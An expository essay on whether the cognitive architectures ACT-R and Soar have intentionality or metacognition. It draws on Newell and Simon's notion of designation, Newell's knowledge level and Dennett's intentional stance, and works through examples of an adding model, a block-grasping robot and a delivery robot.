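# Whether ACT-R and Soar Have Intentionality or Metacognition

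## ACT-R, Soar and the two questions asked about them

ACT-R and Soar are cognitive architectures, which are theories of how a mind is organised, written as working programs. Each consists of a fixed set of memories and processes that, its builders propose, a mind uses for every task, from adding two digits to driving a car. Psychologists use them to explain how people remember, calculate and make mistakes, and computer scientists use them to build agents that can do many kinds of work.

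Programs like ACT-R and Soar raise two old questions about minds. The first is whether their symbols, which appear to stand for things, are really about anything, as a person's belief that it is raining is about the weather. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The programs can also detect some of their own failures and respond to them, so the second question is whether they are then thinking about their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition.

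The psychologist John Anderson and many collaborators developed ACT-R, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace it back to HAM, a 1973 program that modelled little besides human memory. In 1976 Anderson added a store of knowledge about how to do things and named the result ACT. The R, added in 1993, stands for "rational". Anderson had begun to assume that the mind's mechanisms are close to optimal for their environment, and he used that assumption to choose between mechanisms that could not be distinguished by behaviour alone. Later versions added simulated eyes and hands, modelled largely on those of another architecture, EPIC. By 2018 ACT-R had reached version 7, and Ritter and colleagues judged that it was still strongest at modelling memory.

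John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, also at Carnegie Mellon, in the early 1980s. Newell used it as the worked example in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, in which he urged psychologists to build whole theories instead of collecting separate small ones. Anderson and Bothell, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe Soar as Newell's best hypothesis about the architecture of the mind and ACT-R as their own. The two projects' aims have since diverged. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, says that ACT-R mainly aims to model human behaviour, while Soar mainly aims to build general agents with complex abilities. Each project also does some work towards the other's aim. The difference affects how evidence about them should be judged, since never forgetting anything makes an ACT-R model a bad model of a person but may not make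 a Soar agent a bad agent.

### One cycle and one sum

The two programs have different aims but much the same structure. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a long-standing ACT-R researcher, published an outline of that structure, drawing also on Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma. Researchers now call the outline the Common Model of Cognition. It has perceptual and motor parts, a short-term working memory, and two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences, and procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, usually as rules. Learning changes the contents of the long-term memories but never the model's parts or the connections between them.

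The parts work together in a repeating cycle. Perception puts a description of the scene into working memory, which also holds the current goal. Each rule in procedural memory pairs a condition, which tests working memory, with an action, which changes it. The architecture compares the rules with the contents of working memory and selects a single action. The resulting change may start a search of declarative memory, a movement or an adjustment of perception. The results return to working memory through buffers, small areas that connect it to the other parts, and the cycle starts again. Laird notes that in models of human behaviour, selecting and carrying out one action takes about 50 milliseconds.

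For example, the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011), a teaching text for new users, includes a small model that adds 5 and 2 by counting up from 5. Its declarative memory contains a record for each step in the number sequence up to 10, so one record links 5 to 6 and another links 6 to 7. Each record is a chunk, which is a set of labelled slots with values in them. The goal is also a chunk, with slots for the two numbers to add, which hold 5 and 2, and slots for a running sum and a count, which begin empty. The model does the addition with four rules. The first is roughly: if the goal is to add two numbers and there is no sum yet, then set the sum to the first number, set the count to 0, and request the chunk for the number that follows the first.

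| Model's clock (seconds) | What the rule does | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Sets up the goal; requests the number after 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | Raises the sum; requests the number after 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Raises the count; requests the number after 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.35 | Raises the sum; requests the number after 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.45 | Raises the count; requests the number after 7 | 7 | 2 |
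| 0.50 | Finds the count equal to the second number; stops | 7 | 2 |

Two of the four rules fire twice, making six firings in total. The six firings and four waits for declarative memory take 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to the half-second. The request for the number after 7 is wasted because the chunk arrives just as the run ends.

This model doesn't simulate vision or movement. The programmer types in the goal, and the model puts the answer, 7, in a slot. A fuller ACT-R model would read the digits from a display and press a key, in the same experiment that a human volunteer does. It might also skip the counting if its memory already held the fact that 5 and 2 make 7. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) deals with this change from counting to retrieval in learners, who count at first because they have no answers stored and come to rely on retrieval as practice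 strengthens the links between problems and solutions.

A Soar agent could do the sum by the same steps, but its mechanisms differ somewhat. Where ACT-R selects a single rule, Soar selects an operator, which Laird describes as a collection of rules that propose an action, evaluate it and apply it. Rules in Soar fire in parallel, so they can propose several operators at once, and Soar then selects one. If it cannot, it reaches an impasse and creates a structure in working memory that describes the difficulty. An ACT-R model has a fixed set of buffers that hold one chunk each, so it must keep sending intermediate results to declarative memory and retrieving them. Soar's working memory is a network of linked elements with no size limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less suited to modelling the trouble people have in keeping several things in mind at once.

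### Architecture, model and run

"Does ACT-R have beliefs?" sounds like one question, but the name ACT-R covers at least three things.

The architecture does nothing on its own. It contains no goals and no representations of things such as numbers or roads. Laird points out that, with few exceptions, its processes depend only on the form of the data, such as whether an element is a rule or part of a network, and not on which symbols the data contain. Asking whether the architecture has beliefs can therefore only mean asking whether beliefs could exist in machinery of this kind, much as one might ask about the general plan of a brain.

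A model is the architecture plus knowledge for some task. (People who work with Soar usually say "agent".) Ritter and colleagues give the example of Dario Salvucci's driving model. Salvucci wrote facts about lanes and other cars, and rules for when to turn, added them to ACT-R, and connected its vision and motor systems to a car simulator. He later added knowledge of how to dial a telephone, and could then predict how much dialling disturbs driving. The architecture stayed the same throughout. In the adding model, the chunk that links 5 to 6 is the obvious candidate for a belief. It would be a standing belief, the kind people keep while asleep. But a model begins as a text file, and few people would say that a text file has beliefs.

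Finally, there is a run, a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end. In the run above, the sum slot holds a 6 for a fifth of a second. If anything in ACT-R resembles a passing thought rather than a stored opinion, it is something like this brief state.

Claims about metacognition need the same care. Both architectures record in working memory whether, for example, a retrieval succeeded or failed, so every model has raw material for some self-monitoring. The adding model doesn't use it. If the chunk that links 6 to 7 is deleted, the run halts because none of the four rules has a condition that matches a failed retrieval. A fifth rule with that condition would let the model respond to a failure of its own memory without any change to the architecture. So nobody can check the claim that "ACT-R is metacognitive" or "ACT-R is not metacognitive" without knowing which level it refers to,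 such as the architecture or a particular model.

### Intentionality

The modern discussion of intentionality starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon involves "direction toward an object". In judgment something is affirmed or denied, in love something is loved, and in desire something is desired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The object of a mental state need not exist. As Allen (2001) notes in *Intentionality*, a person can want to ride a unicorn even though nobody can ride one. Ordinary physical relations hold only between things that exist, which is why Brentano took intentionality to be what separates the mental from everything else.

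The word invites confusion with "intention". A plan to buy milk is an intention, and it has intentionality, because it is about milk. The belief that the milk has gone off is not an intention at all, yet it has intentionality just as much. Hopes, fears and memories have it too. An ACT-R goal chunk might look like an intention in the everyday sense and the counting chunks do not, but the question of aboutness arises equally for both. (Philosophers also have "intensional", with an s, for a logical feature of certain sentences. It plays no part here.)

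Intentionality is also distinct from consciousness, at least by definition. Consciousness, in the sense that troubles philosophers, is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as how a pain feels or how red looks. A person who believes that 5 is a prime number has a state that is about 5, whether or not believing it feels like anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say that explaining intentionality would not by itself explain consciousness. Some, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, still hold that genuine intentionality depends on consciousness. That is a substantive claim about how the two are related, and it makes sense only if the words mean different things.

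If aboutness were the only issue, the adding model would clearly have it, because even a sentence in a book is about something. The sentences in a book on dinosaurs are about dinosaurs, yet nobody thinks the book has a mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) sets out the usual reply, which is that a book's sentences have only derived intentionality. They are about dinosaurs because writers and readers take them to be. The writers' and readers' own thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about dinosaurs without anyone having to interpret them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats pictures and signposts the same way as words.

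Everyone can agree, then, that the "5" in the adding model has derived intentionality, because a programmer put it there to stand for five and a reader of the output takes it that way. The dispute is over whether it, or anything else in ACT-R or Soar, has original intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if someone showed that a computer had original intentionality, it would be natural to describe it as a computer with a mind. Philosophers who think intentionality rests on ordinary causal patterns in nature, like the one by which smoke means fire, can avoid that conclusion. On their view, things that are not minds could have a basic form of intentionality.

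Allen reports that Searle and Daniel Dennett have both called the intentionality of computers derived. But Dennett went on to say the same of people. On this view, people's bodies are survival machines for their genes, and one cannot say what a mental state is about without knowing what it is for, which evolution explains. If that is right, calling a program's intentionality "only derived" is a much weaker criticism.

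### Metacognition

People have long known the experience of failing to recall a name while being sure that they know it. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart showed by experiment that such feelings of knowing are a reliable guide to what a person can remember. The child psychologist John Flavell introduced the general term "metacognition", and in 1979 defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Flavell included what people know about their attention, memory and problem-solving, and even their thinking about other people. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, explains that Flavell saw metacognition as a branch of social understanding. On this view, a child must be able to attribute states of mind to people, including itself, to have metacognition, and Flavell did not expect that before the end of the preschool years.

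Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens approached the subject through control. Their *Metamemory* (1990) divides mental processes into an object-level, which does the ordinary work of learning and remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object-level. Information passes between the levels in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compare to a telephone handset. In monitoring, which is like listening, the meta-level receives information about how the work is going and updates its model. In control, which is like speaking, the meta-level starts the work, lets it continue, stops it or alters it. The scheme requires both, so it excludes a spy who learns everything but can change nothing, as well as a system that issues commands without receiving any information back. The relation must also be asymmetric, in that the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Two department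 heads who tell each other about their departments exchange information, but neither is the other's meta-level.

A student preparing for an examination uses both monitoring and control. Judging how well each item has been learned is monitoring, and deciding whether to spend more time on the weak items or move on is control. The judgment can guide study even when it is badly wrong. In one experiment, Nelson and Jacob Leonesio told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get it right in the test. These people then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens took results like this as a reason to study self-monitoring as one studies a telescope, including its distortions, without assuming that it gives a true picture of the mind. Inaccurate self-monitoring therefore does not rule out metacognition in ACT-R or Soar, any more than it does in students.

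Flavell's definition and Nelson and Narens's scheme cover slightly different things. A creature with no concept of a mind might still have a feedback loop between two levels. Proust reports evidence that monkeys and rats can decline a trial they are likely to fail, and that infants of 12 to 18 months can register their own errors, well before they can describe a mental state. These abilities can count as metacognition under Nelson and Narens's scheme, but much less easily under Flavell's original account.

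Some cognitive architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, have separate modules that monitor ordinary cognition. The Common Model has none, and its makers do not want to add one. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose using the same memories, rules and cycle for cognition and metacognition, which would then differ only in their subject matter. The system reasons about chess when its working memory holds a description of a chessboard, and about its own reasoning when working memory holds the information that it has failed to select a move and rules respond to that information. On this proposal, the meta-level in Nelson and Narens's two-level picture is a role that the ordinary machinery temporarily takes on.

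### Why the questions come apart, and what "simulated" means

Intentionality concerns how something inside a system relates to what it represents, which is usually outside the system. Metacognition concerns how one part of a system's activity relates to another part. A system might have either one without the other. An animal might have beliefs about where it buried its food but be unable to notice when it has forgotten. A program might monitor and correct its own processing as Nelson and Narens describe, even if its symbols had meaning only for the people who wrote it.

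The two questions are not completely independent, however. Knowledge of cognitive phenomena, in Flavell's phrase, is knowledge *about* something, and Laird and colleagues likewise define metacognition by what the structures in working memory are about. Someone who thinks that a program's symbols have only derived intentionality can still apply these definitions, but must then say that the program has metacognition only in a derived sense, as a diary can contain self-criticism. The feedback scheme is less open to this problem, since one can trace which process sends signals to which without first deciding what the signals mean. But its meta-level must still contain a model of the object-level, and a model is in some sense about the thing it models.

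The two questions also require different kinds of evidence. One can tell whether a rule in an ACT-R model responds to a failed retrieval by reading the rule, but deciding whether the "5" in the goal chunk is about the number five requires a further philosophical premise.

The word "simulated", which people constantly apply to these programs, complicates both questions. Drexel University's *Java ACT-R*, a version of the architecture in another programming language, comes with a description of ACT-R and its relatives as a way of simulating cognition. Simulating a process can mean imitating it, as when a program simulates a furnace without heating anything. A simulated thing can also be an artificial instance of the real thing, as a synthetic diamond is a diamond made by a machine. A single run of the adding model may contain both. The half-second is an imitation, since it is measured on the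 model's own clock and doesn't show how long the computer took. The sum looks more like an artificial instance, since 5 and 2 do make 7 and the program reached the answer by counting. But a philosopher who holds that the numerals mean something only to the reader may not accept that the program, by itself, added anything.

(Nelson and Narens use the word in a further sense again. Their meta-level may contain a "mental simulation" of the object-level, and there the simulation is part of the mind under study and has nothing to do with computers.)

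The two uses require different evidence when applied to metacognition. A formula that exactly reproduced people's confidence ratings would simulate metacognition, in the sense of imitating it, even if no part of the program monitored any other part. The right test of such a simulation is how closely it matches human data. A Soar agent that detected that it was stuck, identified the cause and changed its approach would be a candidate for an artificial instance of metacognition, even if no human ever got stuck in that way or took that long to recover.

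## How a symbol comes to stand for something, according to Newell and Simon

Before Soar existed, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, his colleague at Carnegie Mellon, had worked out an account of what it is for a symbol in a machine to stand for something. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) treat "standing for" as a matter of what a system can do with a symbol. One can therefore apply their account to a running program to determine whether its symbols stand for anything.

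### The hypothesis and its definitions

A physical symbol system, in Newell and Simon's sense, contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures made of symbols. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The system exists in a world that contains other objects, which its expressions can designate. An expression designates an object when a system that has the expression can "either affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". Newell and Simon call this having access to the object through the expression.

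Some expressions designate processes, as a line of a program designates an operation. A system can interpret such an expression if it can carry out the process. Rules in ACT-R and Soar are obvious examples, since they are data that the architecture turns into activity. ("Interpretation" has a different meaning in the dispute over derived intentionality, where the interpreter is a person who takes a sentence to be about dinosaurs.)

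Newell and Simon also place conditions on the system as a whole. What a symbol can designate must not be fixed in advance. The system must have an expression for every process it can perform, and it must be able to build any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must last until something alters or deletes them, and the system must be able to hold a practically unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting these conditions.

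Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. Newell and Simon compare the hypothesis to the doctrine that living things are made of cells, and they look for evidence in working programs and in psychologists' success at modelling human thought as symbol manipulation. The hypothesis concerns intelligent action, so it could be true even if no machine's symbols had original intentionality. Their definition of designation is more relevant to whether a system's symbols are about anything.

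Newell restated that definition in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), adding a process, P. In the version quoted by Augusto (2021) in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, X designates Y for P if, "when P takes X as input, its behavior depends on Y". A pattern therefore designates something only for a particular process, and the same pattern may designate nothing for another. Newell also allowed an object to affect an expression at one time and a process to use that expression later. The expression still designates the object, because the process's behaviour depends on it.

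### Access to structures stored elsewhere

Newell and Simon trace designation, the idea that a symbol can stand for something, to computer memory. In their account, logicians had made progress by treating symbols as meaningless tokens, and early theorists of computation did the same. Designation arrived with list processing in 1956, when programs began to use lists that held the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list contained the data, and were puzzled to learn that there were only symbols leading to other symbols.

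Newell's later work made this kind of access the defining function of a symbol. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, describe symbol tokens as patterns that give access to "distal" structures, which are stored elsewhere in memory. A system needs these tokens because it cannot gather all the relevant knowledge in one place before it starts a computation. Identifying exactly which knowledge the computation will use would require doing the computation first. The system therefore has to fetch knowledge as it goes, which requires a pattern that opens a path to the distal structure, perhaps through a search, and a path for returning the structure's contents.

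The adding model from the ACT-R tutorial contains an example of designation. Partway through its run, the sum slot holds a 6 and a rule requests the number after 6. Let X be the 6 in that request, let Y be the chunk that links 6 to 7, and let P be the retrieval together with the rule that uses the result. If we edit the chunk to link 6 to 9 and change nothing else, the model will give 9 as the sum of 5 and 2. P's behaviour therefore depends on Y, so the 6 designates the chunk. The same test works in Soar, where a slot can hold the identifier of another structure in working memory, and whether a rule that follows the identifier matches depends on that structure's contents.

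This kind of designation is easy to achieve because it requires nothing outside the computer, and anyone who has the program can check it. But the 6 here designates a record in memory. Neither half of the 1975 definition clearly applies to the number six, because nobody can affect a number, or change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. One could say instead that the 6 is about six because the model's records follow the order of the numbers, so that stepping through them amounts to counting. That may be a good reason, but it relies on a match between two structures rather than on access.

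Newell and colleagues hold that symbols provide internal representation, but they do not claim that access within memory amounts to representing the outside world. They treat representing the external world as a function of the whole computational system, which the architecture supports but does not itself provide.

### A block on a table

Suppose a Soar agent controls a robot arm, with a camera above a table that holds one red block. Perception creates a chunk, B1, in working memory, with slots for shape, colour and position. Rules match B1 and send the arm a command to pick up whatever is at that position.

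If someone slides the block ten centimetres to the left, the camera registers the change, the position slot gets a new value and the arm reaches ten centimetres further left, so the agent's behaviour depends on the block. The agent also affects the block when the gripper closes and lifts it, so B1 meets both halves of the definition.

Now disconnect the camera and have a programmer type in the same chunk. The same rules match it and the same commands go out, yet sliding the block no longer makes any difference to them. The arm may still move the block, if the block happens to be where the programmer said. Disconnect the arm too, and B1 designates nothing on the table, although it still gives access to other structures in memory. (If the programmer watches the table and retypes the position whenever the block moves, the dependence returns, but it now runs through a person's eyes.)

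The definition says "either", so one working connection is enough. A camera alone would do if the agent only announced where the block was. But an agent that has to keep track of a block and do things with it needs working sensors and effectors, and no amount of processing can replace them. Vera and Simon (1993) say more generally in *Situated Action* that perceptual and motor processes connect a symbol system to its environment and so provide its semantics, the meanings of its symbols. Many ACT-R models see only a simulated display. Their symbols can meet the same definition, but the objects they designate are items in another program.

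### Laird's procedural semantics

The contents of B1 don't determine what it is about, even though one of its slots contains the word "block". The English word helps only the programmer. As Laird points out, the architecture responds, with few exceptions, only to the form of data, so someone could replace "block" with "xq17" everywhere in the agent's rules and memories, and in the output of its vision system, and the agent would pick up blocks exactly as before.

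According to Laird, data get their meaning from how the agent derives them from perception, how they connect with other data, and how the agent reasons with them and uses them to interact with the world. B1 gets its meaning from the camera's part in creating it, its links to whatever the agent has stored about blocks and tables, and the rules that lead from it to a grasp. Laird calls this a "procedural semantics" because the meaning lies in the procedures that produce and use the data. On this view, symbols can have meaning even though the architecture contains no dictionary that pairs them with things.

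The view is close to Newell's 1980 definition, in which a symbol designates only relative to a process, but it is broader. No unicorn exists for a unicorn symbol to depend on, but the symbol can still be linked to symbols for horses and horns and play a part in the agent's reasoning. Such links and uses may not be enough to give a symbol meaning, and John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to show that they are not.

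Laird mentions a few exceptions, which are symbols whose meanings the architecture fixes. They include the commands that start a module and the signals that indicate whether a module succeeded or failed. When a rule responds to the signal for a failed retrieval, its behavior depends on what happened in memory. By Newell and Simon's standard, a model with no camera or arm can therefore have symbols that designate its own failures, even though it has none that designate anything on a table.

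### Does almost everything contain symbols?

In *Symbol Systems* (2002), Michael Anderson (not the John Anderson of ACT-R) and Don Perlis object that Newell and Simon's definition is so broad that it would be difficult to name a physical entity that could not count as a symbol.

One of Anderson and Perlis's own examples, the Watt governor, supports this. It regulates a steam engine with spinning arms, which rise as the engine speeds up and so close a valve. Let X be the angle of the arms, Y the speed of the engine and P the valve mechanism. When the mechanism takes the angle as input, its behavior depends on the speed, so the angle designates the speed under the 1980 formula. Yet Anderson and Perlis present the governor as a device that carries information by direct causal coupling, which they contrast with denotation.

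The natural answer is that a governor is not a symbol system, whatever its arms designate. It cannot combine angles into expressions, store one for later or use one to stand for something else. Anderson and Perlis explain that Newell came to define symbols in terms of symbol systems, which he equated with universal machines, those that can carry out any computation given the right program. This definition rules out governors, rocks and thermostats. ACT-R and Soar meet the stricter standard, since they mostly build and rearrange structures.

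Defenders of the hypothesis have not always kept to the stricter standard. Advocates of "situated action" held that much intelligent behaviour arises from direct interaction with the surroundings and needs few or no internal symbols. Vera and Simon replied that these advocates' own programs were full of symbols. Pengi, a game-playing program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, has an internal state for "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", which Vera and Simon count as a symbol. Anderson and Perlis agree about Pengi but are much less convinced by the same claim about Rodney Brooks's robots. In Genghis, a six-legged robot, a controller repeatedly adds up the horizontal positions of the legs and sends the total to all of them, so that when one leg swings forward the others shift back to compensate. Although the numbers track the legs, Anderson and Perlis think it more natural to see causal coupling here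 than symbols, and they point out that stretching the word "symbol" to cover Genghis would not remove the difference between Genghis and Pengi.

Defining "symbol" too broadly also leaves the hypothesis with little content. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who argue that if any signal counts as a symbol, everyone except dualists and mystics already accepts the sufficiency claim. The hypothesis is then only that a digital machine could be intelligent.

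So the stricter standard saves the hypothesis, but it does less to show that symbols are about anything. Unlike a governor, ACT-R can recombine its symbols, but recombination doesn't connect a symbol to the world. B1 designates the block in much the same way that the governor's arms designate the engine's speed. Philosophers who see a basic form of intentionality in smoke that means fire can accept this, but anyone who thinks the governor's arms are about nothing needs some further reason to think that B1 is about a block.

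### Can a symbol designate the wrong thing?

A good account of aboutness should explain how people can be wrong about what is in front of them. Suppose someone replaces the block with a red mug, and the vision system labels the mug a block. The arm's movements now depend on the mug, and the gripper lifts it, so B1 designates the mug under the definition. A person who reached for the mug thinking it was a block would be making a mistake, but nothing in the definition corresponds to that mistake.

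Or suppose that someone covers the camera and then pockets the block. On Newell's 1980 version, B1 still designates the block because the block affected the chunk earlier, and the outdated value in the position slot looks more like an error. But the definition covers only which object an expression gives access to, not what would make a slot's contents a true or false claim about that object. And where no object ever existed, as with unicorns, there is nothing to designate. This puts designation among the ordinary physical relations that Brentano contrasted with intentionality.

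The best reply on the defenders' side comes from Vera and Simon. They write that certain patterns of stimulation may cause a system to create the symbol CAT, which designates a cat. This does not guarantee that a cat is there, because the encoding process may not be accurate. Their idea works best if one separates the symbol in general from its particular occurrences. CAT designates cats because cats normally evoke it, and because it leads to stored information about cats and to actions such as petting them. If a fox evokes it, that occurrence is a mistake by the standard of this general pattern.

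This account handles occasional errors well but has more trouble with regular ones. If the vision system labels every red mug a block, red mugs are part of the general pattern too, and one could equally say that its symbol designates blocks-or-red-mugs and is never wrong. To call the encoding unveridical, one must already know that the symbol is supposed to stand for blocks. The designer knows that, but a standard that comes from the designer gives the symbol only derived intentionality. Other theories of content base the standard on a system's history of learning or on biological function. Vera and Simon say they cannot set out a whole theory of denotation in their article, and they refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke.

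Newell, for his part, claimed less for the definition than his critics sometimes suppose. Port, in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, reproduces a passage from the 1980 paper in which Newell explains that the notion of a symbol is internal to his concept of a symbol system. That these are the same symbols that people use every day is, he says, a hypothesis. The problem of error counts against that hypothesis as it stands, since human symbols can be wrong in a way that designation alone does not capture. It leaves the definition intact as a description of how machines use their memories. (Newell also described systems at what he called the knowledge level, purely by what they know and what they want, and talk of false belief fits more easily there.)

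### Rosenbloom's revision

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, has since removed designation from the definition of a symbol. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines a symbol as an atom, distinct from other symbols and not divisible into them. Symbols may combine into structures and may designate a process or an object, but they don't have to do either. Rosenbloom distinguishes designating objects inside the system from designating objects outside it, and connects the latter with grounding. The Common Model of Cognition had already stopped requiring every symbol to designate. Rosenbloom still thinks a system needs designation somewhere to mean anything, or even to work.

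Rosenbloom revised the hypothesis for two reasons. First, methods that calculate with quantities such as probabilities and activations had succeeded. A universal symbol system can imitate these calculations, but building them out of symbol manipulation would be too slow, because a mind has to do them as fast as it handles symbols. Second, the success of neural networks seemed to show that intelligent action might not need traditional symbols at all. Neither reason involved the problem of error. His revised hypothesis is that "hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action", where a hybrid symbol is one that can carry numerical metadata, as a chunk in ACT-R carries an activation. A companion hypothesis is the same claim about cognitive architectures.

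He then argues that neural networks are themselves hybrid symbol systems, in which each node is a symbol and its activation is the metadata. In his example, a pattern of activations across the input nodes designates the word "Allen", and the word designates Allen Newell. The nodes in the middle layers designate only the operations of adding up inputs and transforming the sum, not objects. If this is right, the achievements of neural networks, which had looked like evidence against the old hypothesis, are evidence for the new one.

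This revision strengthens the triviality objection, because once the nodes of a simple network count as symbols, it is hard to think of a computing system that could show hybrid symbols to be unnecessary. But it also makes questions about aboutness clearer. Showing that ACT-R and Soar manipulate symbols no longer establishes that the symbols are about anything, so one has to ask case by case what each symbol designates and how. Much remains to be explained even in Rosenbloom's own example, where the processes that translate between words and activations lie outside the network and the word "Allen" plays no part in what happens inside it. If someone changed the translation so that the same activations went with a different name, the activations would designate a different man, though every step inside the network would be the same.

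## Describing the architectures by their beliefs and goals

People usually predict each other's behavior from beliefs and goals. If you know that a colleague wants coffee and knows where the café is, you can guess where they will go without knowing anything about neurons. Newell (1981) argued in *The Knowledge Level* that we can describe computer systems this way too, and that such descriptions capture something as real as the program's code. Such descriptions also allow for false beliefs, which the definition of designation did not, so the knowledge level looks like a better place to search for aboutness in ACT-R and Soar.

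### Knowledge, goals and one law

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, as circuits carrying voltages, as logic elements handling bits, and as a program handling symbols. Each level has its own laws, and someone working at one can mostly ignore the level below. Newell added a level above the program, which describes the system as an agent with no structure beyond a body, knowledge and goals.

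Newell's law for the knowledge level is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. "Select" means only that the action becomes a candidate. If two actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects both, and the principle does not determine which it will perform. The principle also does not describe how the agent works out what to do.

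Newell then defines knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. He concedes that this may seem backwards, but it works in practice because an observer can see much of the agent's environment, infer its fairly stable goals from its past behaviour, and use both to predict what it will do next.

Newell distinguished knowledge from stored data because a finite structure can yield any number of facts. From a chess position, for example, a player can work out many facts that bear on the next move, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, or could if the bishop moved. Nobody stores all these facts in advance. To have the knowledge, a system needs both data and processes that get the facts out when they matter, which Newell sums up as "Representation = Knowledge + Access".

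One of his examples, the mutilated chessboard, illustrates how much access matters. The task is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corner squares have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Someone who treats the problem as a choice among layouts faces a hopeless search. Someone who counts colours can see that the task is impossible. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and every domino covers one of each. The impossibility follows from the rules and the board under either representation, but only the second makes it easy to access.

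At the knowledge level, Newell credits an agent with knowing everything that follows from the statements it knows, so a person who understands a board puzzle already knows the answer. Real people can spend an hour looking for it, so Newell calls the level an approximation, and "a relatively poor one on many occasions". It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but poorly for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

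Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because it cannot describe whole ranges of behaviour. Limited memory and slow thinking are only part of the reason. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which, but a complete list of her knowledge and goals would not reveal her choice, because her goals conflict. Newell says the princess faces the dilemma, not the scientist describing her.

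### A parcel for Dr Ames

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) defines a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. Suppose a Soar agent controls a delivery robot that has a parcel for Room 12 and has reached a junction. The agent knows that the left corridor leads to Room 12 and that the right one leads only to the stairs. An observer who knows this will predict that the robot turns left.

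Inside the agent, rules propose both turns as operators. Another rule matches the destination and the stored map, and adds a preference that marks the left turn as best. When no more rules can fire, the architecture compares the preferences and selects the left turn. The observer didn't need these details to predict the left turn, and could have made the same prediction about an ACT-R model or a human porter.

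Now suppose the agent learned yesterday, in the mail room, that Dr Ames works in Room 12. In the 1989 version of Soar, all long-term knowledge took the form of rules, and a rule's contents could enter working memory only when its conditions matched what was already there. Suppose the rule the agent learned has two conditions, that the name is Ames and that the agent is in the mail room. Today someone at the junction hands it a parcel marked "Dr Ames", with no room number.

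The observer reasons that the agent will turn left because it wants to reach Dr Ames, knows where Dr Ames works and knows the way. But the rule does not match because the agent is not in the mail room. Nothing marks either turn as better, so the agent reaches an impasse and may well end up exploring the stairs.

If someone hands the agent the same parcel in the mail room, it goes straight to Room 12, so the failed prediction can't be explained by saying that the agent never knew where Dr Ames works. Nor can it be explained by saying that the agent knows the fact in one place and forgets it in another, because at the knowledge level an agent never forgets what it has learned. To predict what the agent does in both cases, the observer has to read the rule's conditions, which means describing the agent at the symbol level.

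Soar's builders worried about failures like the invented one. Rosenbloom and colleagues concluded that Soar was good at handling knowledge of how to act, but that significant questions remained about its knowledge of facts and past events, mainly because the agent could learn only by forming new rules. Soar later gained separate memories for facts and experiences, but searches of those memories can also fail.

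An ideal knowledge-level agent would never have a failed retrieval to notice. Newell defines knowledge in terms of the agent's environment, and he adds in a note that an agent needs symbols for its internal states to control its own processing. A pure knowledge-level description of Soar therefore leaves out the events that any case for its metacognition depends on.

### Dennett's stance and Newell's level

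Daniel Dennett had reached a similar idea from philosophy. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from physics, or more easily from what its designer built it to do. For a chess program, both methods are laborious, and it is easier to treat the program as a rational player that wants to win. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. One works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

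Newell wrote that he and Dennett were trying to characterise "exactly the same class of systems", but they differed over what makes the characterisation true. Dennett tied it to an observer who adopts the intentional stance, whereas Newell held that the levels of a computer system exist as much as anything does. He argued that one can describe any object by its mass, but not every circuit can be described in terms of logic, and not every system built from logic elements is a symbol system. Likewise, whether something has a knowledge level is a fact about it, so a claim that it does could be wrong.

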